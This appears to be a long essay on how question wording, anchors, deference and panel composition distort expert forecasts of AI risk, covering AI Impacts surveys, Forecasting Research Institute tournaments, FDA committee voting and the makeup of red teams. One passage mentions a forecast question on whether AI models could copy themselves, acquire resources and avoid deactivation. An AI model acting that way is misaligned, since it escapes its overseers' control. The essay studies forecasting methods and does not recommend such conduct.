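Even well-informed panel members have little basis for a precise estimate of catastrophic risk, so their answers depend partly on how the organiser words the question and which numbers they have already seen. Two panels with the same opinions can therefore publish very different figures.

### Anchoring, framing and updating

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that they usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, each participant watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median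 estimate was 25% among those who got a 10 and 45% among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors gives a measure of the pull:

$$\frac{45-25}{65-10} \approx 0.36$$

A value of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect on people's answers, and a value of 1 would mean that their answers differed by as much as the numbers on the wheel did.

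Framing is a change in people's answers when the same thing is described in different words. Unlike anchoring, it doesn't require a number that pulls answers toward it. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a sure outcome to a gamble when they read that it would save 200 of 600 people. Only 22% preferred it when they read that 400 of the 600 would die.

A forecaster who goes from 2% to 4% after learning that a careful panel said 10% may be updating sensibly, because the panel's figure is evidence. A clean test of anchoring therefore uses an irrelevant number, such as the last two digits of a phone number, which shouldn't change the answer at all. The equivalent test of framing randomly splits a panel and gives each half a different wording of the same question. If one wording instead describes a narrower event, it shouldn't get a higher probability than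 the other.

Most numbers that AI panels see are at least slightly informative, which makes anchoring hard to separate from updating. Wording is easier to study.

### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues built several wording experiments into the 2023 AI Impacts survey. When they asked when something would happen, they gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in how many years the event would become that likely. They gave the other half fixed periods and asked how likely the event was within each. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years.

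Respondents who supplied years put the chance at 50% after 17 years, or about 2040. Those who supplied probabilities put it at 50% after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, so it depends on the organisers' decision to split respondents equally between the two versions of the question.

This 17-year gap is larger than any gap between groups of respondents that Grace and colleagues reported for the same forecast, the largest of which was 11 years, between people who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. It also exceeds the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement is still informative because the organisers used both versions of the question in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date. Wording seems to distort the date more than the trend.

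Anchoring is one possible explanation. A respondent without a firm view may take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years as a guide to the timescale and spread the probabilities across it. But naming a year is also a different task from naming a probability, and the experiment changed both the task and the numbers shown. Giving one group periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and another group 5, 10 and 20 would isolate the effect of the numbers. If the numbers act as anchors, the second group should expect capable machines sooner.

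### Tasks or occupations

The gap was much larger when Grace and colleagues asked about jobs. They asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and covered what is feasible, not what employers would adopt. That removes the most obvious reasons to predict a later date for occupations than for tasks, yet the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys that included both questions, beginning in 2016.

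The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. That last estimate gave them a late anchor for the question about occupations. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know which difference matters.

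A third approach gives some reason to prefer the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This isn't decisive, since the slowest areas could delay the last few tasks, but it suggests that the date of 2116 doesn't reflect what researchers see in their own work.

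### Three versions of the extinction question

The survey's extinction question also came in three versions, each given to a different random group. The table shortens the wordings, which AI Impacts gives in full.

| What the respondent estimated | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
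| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the second row should be no higher than the one in the first, but it is twice as high. A likely reason is that the second row's wording describes how extinction could happen, and people often find an event easier to believe when they can picture how it would happen.

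The doubling overstates the difference, because so many respondents choose either 5% or 10% that a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The underlying difference is four percentage points (47% against 51%), or about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The time limit had a slightly clearer effect, in the logically required direction.

Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers. When respondents rated how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of them saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The example made no detectable difference to their ratings. People may have firmer opinions about whether a field deserves more support than about the probability of an unprecedented event.

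### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. The graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI when they answered in percentages.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

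The new answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. Both medians are within a factor of three of the newborn example, which is what anchoring would produce in people without a settled view. The original answers may also have been anchored, since people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 0 and 100.

The follow-up also changed both the examples and the answer format. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) disagreed about which change was responsible, and one proposed an experiment that would show some people rare events expressed as percentages and others fairly common events expressed as odds. If the examples matter most, only the first group should give tiny estimates.

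Critics of expert surveys have used the result to argue that a researcher who says 5% may mean a tiny probability. Katja Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that a person who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. She also knows of no other study that has found such an effect.

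These are good answers to the idea that respondents round badly, but weaker ones to anchoring, which can happen even when respondents have no existing belief to misreport. A researcher who has never considered the question may come up with an estimate on the spot, and would have come up with a different one after reading about lightning. Grace and colleagues accept that anchoring could affect their participants, though they think technical training may offer some protection.

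An employee of the Institute similarly argued that most of the tournament's experts already had views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. If low-odds examples reduced that median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would be about 1 in 33,000. The public experiment can't show whether experts' estimates would move that far, or at all.

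### Predicting colleagues' votes

An organiser can also change the meaning of an answer after collecting it. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in summer 2025, panellists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it could write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks.

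Murphy and colleagues asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. This is practical because the organisers can count votes and reward the members who predicted them well, whereas no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid".

The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur. But a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

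Suppose a member thinks there is a probability $p$ that progress will really be rapid. If it is, a share $a$ of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, a share $b$ will say so anyway. The member's expected vote share $v$ is then

$$v = pa + (1-p)b, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{v-b}{a-b}$$

The table shows what a predicted vote of 23% would mean under different assumptions about the voters.

| Would vote "rapid" if it were true | Would vote "rapid" if it weren't | Implied probability |
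|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The reported figure has to match the member's belief only in the first row, where every voter judges correctly. Readers can't tell from the published answers which row is closest to the truth, because members didn't say how reliable they expected their colleagues to be.

After readers objected, the Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, in late 2025. Under the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This is clumsier but matches what members actually predicted. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Institute asked members in spring 2026 for timelines for the rapid scenario, which show more directly when they expect it.

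The scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Critics complained that the slowest scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that nobody could choose "slower than this". One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even so, a list of three makes the middle option look normal. If the organisers had split the rapid scenario into two, members would probably have given the two parts more than 23% in total, because people tend to give every option on a list some weight.

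### Five percent and three percent

Two surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was about 5%. In the University College London survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People tend to quote whichever figure fits their own view of whether the danger is serious or a distraction.

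In principle, every researcher could put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% without any of them naming it as their main worry. Someone who gives extinction that chance may be almost certain that AI will spread false information, and may name that instead.

This pattern also appears within a single survey by AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower. So a group with a median extinction estimate of 5% worried more about deepfakes than about such a catastrophe, much as the London respondents did.

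The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They put 3.4% of responses under existential risk, but had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because one response could belong to as many as three categories, the four together cover at most about 10% of responses, which is three times the headline figure but still a small minority.

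Each team's interests shaped the question it asked. AI Impacts, which studies the long-run future of AI with funding from organisations that work to reduce AI's risks, asked nearly all its respondents about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues study the social side of science and think a few powerful voices dominate the debate about AI. They object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other concerns. They asked an open question instead, and present the answers as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

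Their objection has some merit, since naming extinction in a question draws attention to it. But an open question that allows only one answer will also make almost any unlikely disaster look unimportant, even if many people take it seriously. Each team could get a result that suited its outlook without distorting anything.

### Anchors that members bring with them

Panel members may arrive with an anchor that the organiser never mentioned. The AI Impacts surveys attracted wide publicity, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion may have been stable, or later respondents may have heard the earlier figure and started from it. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. They may have picked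 a familiar round number that means "unlikely but possible".

A shared anchor has the same effect as a shared bias. Suppose panel members' own views average 2%, and a published figure pulls each member 36% of the way towards it, the same proportion as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. If everyone has read that the risk is 10%, their mean becomes 2% + 0.36 × 8% = 4.9%. If everyone has read that it is 0.1%, the mean becomes 1.3%. The two means differ almost fourfold, although the members began with the same views.

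Specialists may be less swayed by a new number because they already have their own estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups saw each other's forecasts, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. If seeing another number were enough to shift their estimates, the two groups' forecasts should have converged.

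That is evidence against strong anchoring on the other side's figures, but it doesn't show where either side's original estimate came from. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which estimates of extinction risk circulate widely. A well-known example is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which suggests a very low number for human extinction. Each group may have had good reasons for its starting point, or may have adjusted too little from a figure it saw early on.

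An experiment could test whether specialists resist anchors or are anchored to different numbers. The organiser would ask specialists and non-specialists which published estimates they remember, then randomly show half of each group a high number and the other half a low one, with everyone knowing that the number is meaningless. If the number shifted specialists' answers less than non-specialists', specialists would be harder to anchor during a survey. If specialists' answers still clustered around the estimates they remembered, the organiser could suspect that those estimates had anchored them earlier, but couldn't be sure, because people also remember figures they find convincing.

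## Deference and shared assumptions among panel members

Panel members can shift their estimates towards a colleague's as well as towards a published one. Suppose a member privately puts some risk at 20%, hears a famous researcher on the same panel say 5%, and then answers 8%. The panel's mean falls, but whether the panel is better informed depends on why the member moved.

A panel member who changes a rating after hearing a famous researcher's may have been persuaded by a good reason, for example that the attack under discussion needs equipment that only a few laboratories own. In that case, the same reason from a student should have worked equally well. If the member changed the rating only because the researcher is famous, that is deference. An organiser could separate the two by showing some members the argument without the researcher's name, and others the name and rating without the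 argument.

Panel members herd in sequence when they defer to those who answered earlier. If they vote aloud one after another, the fifth can infer something from the first four votes and may follow them against their own reading of the evidence. Members can also agree without anyone changing their view, because those who trained together and read the same reports may all arrive with the same estimate, such as 5%.

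Deference is often sensible, as when a cardiologist who can't follow a trial's statistics trusts the statistician on the panel. But if nine members adopt the tenth's estimate, readers see ten experts agreeing when they have only one person's judgement.

### How many opinions a panel holds

A standard formula converts the size of a panel into an effective number of independent opinions. Suppose each of $n$ members makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the panel's mean is then

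$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

A panel of $m$ members with unrelated errors would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 40 members and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40/12.7, or about 3.1. The forty carry roughly the information of three independent people.

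| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, so recruiting more people of the same kind soon stops helping. Recruiting from a different community helps more. If the 40 members come from two groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, the effective number rises to about six.

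The correlation $r$ in the formula is between members' errors, not their answers. If two members both say 5% and the truth is 5%, they agree but neither has made an error. An organiser can therefore estimate $r$ directly only on questions with known answers.

Forecasters' errors on such questions are far from identical. If everyone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had made the same mistakes, taking the median couldn't have improved accuracy as much as the Forecasting Research Institute found. AI judges may share more of their errors. According to the blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, Guneet Kohli found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

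### Seeing other people's answers

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw none of the others' answers, while the rest saw either the group's average or everyone's individual answers. Seeing others' answers narrowed the range of estimates without making the group's average more accurate, and made the students more confident.

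The range of a panel's estimates can narrow without anyone learning anything. For example, five members might give estimates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10%, with a mean of 5.8%. If each member then moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 3.9%, 4.9%, 5.4%, 6.9% and 7.9%. This halves the range but leaves the mean unchanged.

The mean changes only if some people move further than others, so its accuracy depends on who moves. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) arranged online participants in networks and let them revise their estimates after seeing their contacts' answers. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor first estimates revised them more than people with good ones. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate. This made it more accurate if the central person's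 estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

Both experiments used questions with definite answers, where people who know more have some reason to stick to their estimates. When a panel estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, the members who stick to their estimates may be the best informed or just the most committed to their views. An organiser who lets members see each other's estimates can't tell which of these two groups is shifting the mean.

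### Voting in turn and voting together

Until 1 August 2007, experts on the FDA's advisory committees announced and explained their votes one at a time. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting by electronic button, with explanations afterwards, because it feared that later voters were following earlier ones.

A simple model shows how voting in turn can make a panel less accurate. Suppose eleven members vote one after another on whether a drug is safe, and each member's private assessment has a 70% chance of being right. If the first two vote yes, a third member who privately leans towards no has two assessments against one, and does better to vote yes. The same is true of every later member, so the remaining votes add no information. If members follow their own assessment whenever the evidence is balanced, the panel reaches the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A simple majority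 of eleven simultaneous votes would be wrong about 8% of the time.

Real committees discuss the evidence for hours before they vote, so members know more about each other's reasons than the model assumes. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change of procedure to estimate how often members herded. An earlier version of their work, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), describes a dataset of more than ten thousand votes. They estimated that about half the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9% of sequential votes were cases of herding. The second figure is much lower because a willing follower often agrees with the earlier voters anyway. Both figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe a private assessment.

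On a committee of twelve, nine per cent is about one vote, which can make an 11–1 vote unanimous but seldom changes the outcome.

Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* names Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou among the researchers who thought the discussion mattered as well as the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 drug and device meetings from 1999 to 2016. The table gives raw figures, and its last two rows cover drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label.

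| | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| Share of questions that members put to each other | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs that later received a new boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The researchers argue that members have less need to ask questions before a vote when they expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before casting their own. They measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, calculating how much space the words spoken at each meeting took up. Discussions became broader after the change, and this broadening accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

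The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Every committee switched on the same day, so none kept the old system and could serve as a comparison. Adjusting for differences in products and members reduces the estimated fall in unanimity from 19 percentage points to 12. A difficult drug can also broaden the discussion and split the vote without either causing the other. The drop in withdrawals is based on only eleven drugs, and the older ones had been on the market longer, so their problems had more time to appear. The difference in boxed warnings is too large to attribute to chance, but the extra years on the market could also explain part of it.

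FDA committees had broader discussions when their members came from a wider range of professions, and also when their members had larger financial conflicts of interest. The researchers suggest that the FDA lets people with such conflicts serve when they have unusual expertise.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* (Broniatowski and Magee, 2013) examined meetings of the panel on circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Simple herding would predict the opposite, with later voters joining the majority. But the study included only meetings with a minority, so it left out unanimous votes, which complete herding would produce. Speaking order may also matter in other ways, for instance if early speakers choose which issues the panel discusses.

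Members also differ in how readily they disagree. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 49 device meetings from 2011 to 2016, all after the switch to simultaneous voting. Members who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote against approval. The odds of voting against were 2.4 times as high for experts who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians as for doctors. Newcomers may defer more because they are less sure of themselves, although the study couldn't show their reasons.

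Biostatisticians made up 16% of the members of unanimous panels and 11% of the members of panels that split, a difference of about half a person on a typical panel of eleven. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues think statisticians help other members understand the data, which would be persuasion. But members who simply deferred to the statistician would produce the same unanimous vote. Panels with clearer data could also agree more easily, regardless of who was on them.

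### Four months of argument about AI

Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement. The specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed widely after four months of debate. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The medians for a catastrophe from AI that killed more than a tenth of humanity were 12% and 2.13%.

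Karger and colleagues found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. Forecasters are unlikely to be embarrassed by a prediction for 2100. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this account but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. It is more telling that the same people overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run, a mistake that people who mostly talk to those who share their views could easily make.

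Some participants complained that others had put in little effort, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates converged very little.

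The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement. One was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer to even one of the best such questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

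The two groups can fail to converge without either being stubborn. Suppose both see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying each group's odds by five moves the concerned group from 25% to 62.5% and the sceptics from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them in percentage points has more than doubled. In that case, the source of their initial estimates matters more than the months of discussion.

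The two groups also agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. A panel drawn from either group could therefore agree almost unanimously on the risk this century while sharing an assumption about timing that the other group rejects.

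### Anonymous rounds

Anonymity in a Delphi study should reduce deference to famous members, but it can't prevent deference to the majority, since members see how the others answered. In their study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues wanted members to learn from each other's reasoning, and wanted to remove disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. Both are good reasons for members to change their answers, but a member who has simply lost confidence also moves towards the majority.

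The study's headline figures are panel averages, which don't show how far members moved between rounds, but they do suggest that members remained far apart. For dangerous AI capabilities, which 120 experts rated, the confidence interval extends about five points either side of the mean. If the interval was calculated in the usual way, individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Any pressure to conform was too weak to bring the panel close to a single answer.

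That interval also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If those errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 120 experts would count as about nine independent people, and the margin of error would be about 18 points either way instead of five. The published interval widens when panel members disagree more, so it would not reflect a mistake they all shared.

Other researchers could use the study's public data to examine which panel members changed their estimates. Members who did so after reading a new argument, and repeated that argument in their own comments, were probably persuaded by it. Those who moved towards the average but left their comments unchanged are more likely to have deferred to the others.

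### A shared outlook among evaluators

Outside evaluators may agree with AI companies because they belong to the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and the evaluators those companies hire. The two groups often share professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which Kalkar and colleagues warn could create an ideological "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny.

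They cite two publications, from 2025 and 2026, to support the claim, but don't measure how similar the two groups' views are. Miranda Bogen co-wrote both, so they aren't two fully independent opinions. The description is still plausible, because the same few organisations evaluate several companies' models. Even the field's critics belong to overlapping groups. Uma Kalkar took part in the Delphi study of 272 experts, and her co-author Reva Schwartz is one of the study's named authors.

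People in a small field may share views because they share evidence. Evaluators and company staff read the same test results and study the same incidents, so some agreement between them is to be expected. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, and few people attribute that agreement to social ties among doctors.

This is a good defence of evaluators' honesty but a poor one of their independence. The formula for the effective number of opinions gives the same result whether errors are correlated because people are friends or because they rely on the same flawed test. Even people who don't know each other can make the same error. In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public made nearly the same forecast of AI agents' time horizon, and it was out of date almost immediately.

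Judging whether evaluators agree with companies too much also requires a suitable comparison, because any two groups of specialists will agree more than two groups of strangers. A fairer comparison would give the same test results to evaluators, company staff and equally qualified people with no ties to either, such as security engineers from banking. If the evaluators' ratings were closer to the staff's than the outsiders' ratings were, the shared test results couldn't explain the difference. The evaluators' greater experience with AI could, so the study would also need questions with known answers to check whether evaluators and staff made the same mistakes.

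A shared outlook probably affects what evaluators look for more than how harshly they report what they find. METR disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, and Apollo Research complained publicly about OpenAI's restrictions, so familiarity hasn't stopped either from criticizing the companies.

### Whom AI safety researchers follow

Collecting survey answers privately prevents herding during the survey, but it can't undo herding that began earlier, when prominent people published their estimates one after another and others read them. In the tournament, the background material for the question on AI extinction mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of 10%. One participant, who had answered 22%, suspected that others saw 10% as the pessimist's position and didn't want to look more extreme.

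In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums where people often discuss AI risk answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. They were volunteers, and many forum users aren't researchers, so their answers can't show how common deference is among people who work on AI safety. Surveys of AI safety researchers usually ask only for probabilities. The May 2021 survey, for example, asked its 44 respondents for two probabilities but not how they had arrived at them.

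Deference could greatly reduce the information in a survey of 44 people. Suppose half of the respondents had adopted the estimate of one respected colleague, while the other 22 had worked out their own. The mean would then give that colleague half the weight, and the 44 answers would carry less information than four independent ones. The mean might still be more accurate than the average of 44 independent guesses if the colleague had thought about the question far more carefully than anyone else, but presenting it as the combined judgement of 44 people would be misleading.

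Organisers could ask each respondent for two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. If the second set clustered much more tightly than the first, deference would be a likely cause. The first set wouldn't be fully independent, since respondents can't forget what they have read. Organisers could therefore also ask respondents to name the person or report that influenced them most, because twenty people who name the same report shouldn't count as twenty separate sources.

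## Who sits on red teams and rating panels, human or AI

A red team produces a list of faults rather than an average, so a fault makes the list if one member finds it, even if nine others miss it. Twenty members who think alike may all miss the same dangerous fault. That can be a worse problem than similar thinking causes in a survey, where twenty respondents who all rely on one report add less information to the mean than their number suggests.

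### The chance that anyone finds a fault

Suppose member $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of finding a particular fault, and the members work independently. The chance that they all miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$C = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If a chatbot sometimes recommends an unsafe dose of a children's medicine, a paediatric nurse might find the fault 30% of the time and a software engineer 2% of the time. Ten engineers working independently would then have an 18% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Replacing two of the engineers with nurses would raise the chance to 58% (1 − 0.98⁸ × 0.7²). A panel of only engineers would need about 43 people to match that.

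Engineers will be better at finding other faults. If an engineer has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in the chatbot's file handling and a nurse has a 2% chance, ten engineers have a 97% chance of finding it, and eight engineers and two nurses still have a 94% chance. Replacing two engineers with nurses lowers the chance of finding the file flaw by about three percentage points and raises the chance of finding the medicine flaw by 40. The loss is small because the ninth and tenth engineers would mostly have found what the other eight had already found.

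The formula fails if members tend to miss the same faults. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured this overlap among AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which errors each system caught. Their own system caught 47% of the false or distorted citations, and a general-purpose coding agent with the same instructions caught 27%. Together, the two would have found 47% if the agent caught nothing the other system missed, and 61% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their catches was only about 0.04, so the true figure was close to 61%. Other pairs overlapped much more, with correlations of up to 0.54 across all types of error. An organiser can't tell from success rates alone how much two members' catches overlap.

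### Who does the testing

Red teams have seldom been as varied as recommended. In the Google DeepMind study *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) noted that most red-teamers in earlier work identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. Very few reports gave the testers' demographics, and teams whose organisers hadn't tried to recruit widely were probably even less varied. Most of the attacks were in English.

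Testers' professional backgrounds are uneven too. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. The 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), all in or close to red teaming in China, included company staff, outsourced workers, university researchers and employees of independent testing firms.

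Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects that different red teams explored. They took conversations from an early Anthropic exercise, a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference and their own study, and added conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software then grouped the conversations by subject. The table shows four of the twenty groups, as shares of each source's conversations.

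| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

Each team concentrated on something the other two nearly ignored, and all three nearly ignored the largest source of users' complaints. The organisers had also given the testers different tasks, so their backgrounds may not have caused the difference. In the STAR study, for example, some testers' instructions specified which demographic group to target. Users also flag answers that are merely useless, so some of the gap between the teams' findings and users' complaints may have little to do with safety.

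Still, the pattern fits a complaint in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) that red teams cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulators or already controversial, but neglect slower harms such as the marginalisation of dialects. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends adding members of the public, who need no skill in attacking AI systems. Because they use products in ways experts don't anticipate, they can run into faults experts would never look for.

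### Recruitment and terms

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI first sets its testing goals and priority areas, then chooses a team to suit them from individual specialists, academic groups and firms that sell red-teaming services. The best mix of testers may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. If the company overlooks an area, such as children's medicines, it won't look for people who know about it, such as nurses. OpenAI partly deals with this by letting outside testers propose further areas once they have started.

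The company also decides which version of the model the testers can use, writes their instructions and specifies what they must hand in. Testers who see non-public information will probably also have to sign a confidential contract, as other outside evaluators do.

Red-teaming exercises differ widely in length, rules and incentives. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some organisers forbade particular actions, limited the number of queries or required reports in a fixed format. Testers worked for a set fee, for prize money or out of a wish to make AI safer. Offering a prize for every obvious fault can narrow the search by encouraging all the testers to look for the same ones. Weidinger and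 colleagues instead paid their testers by the hour, which gave the testers no reason to rush.

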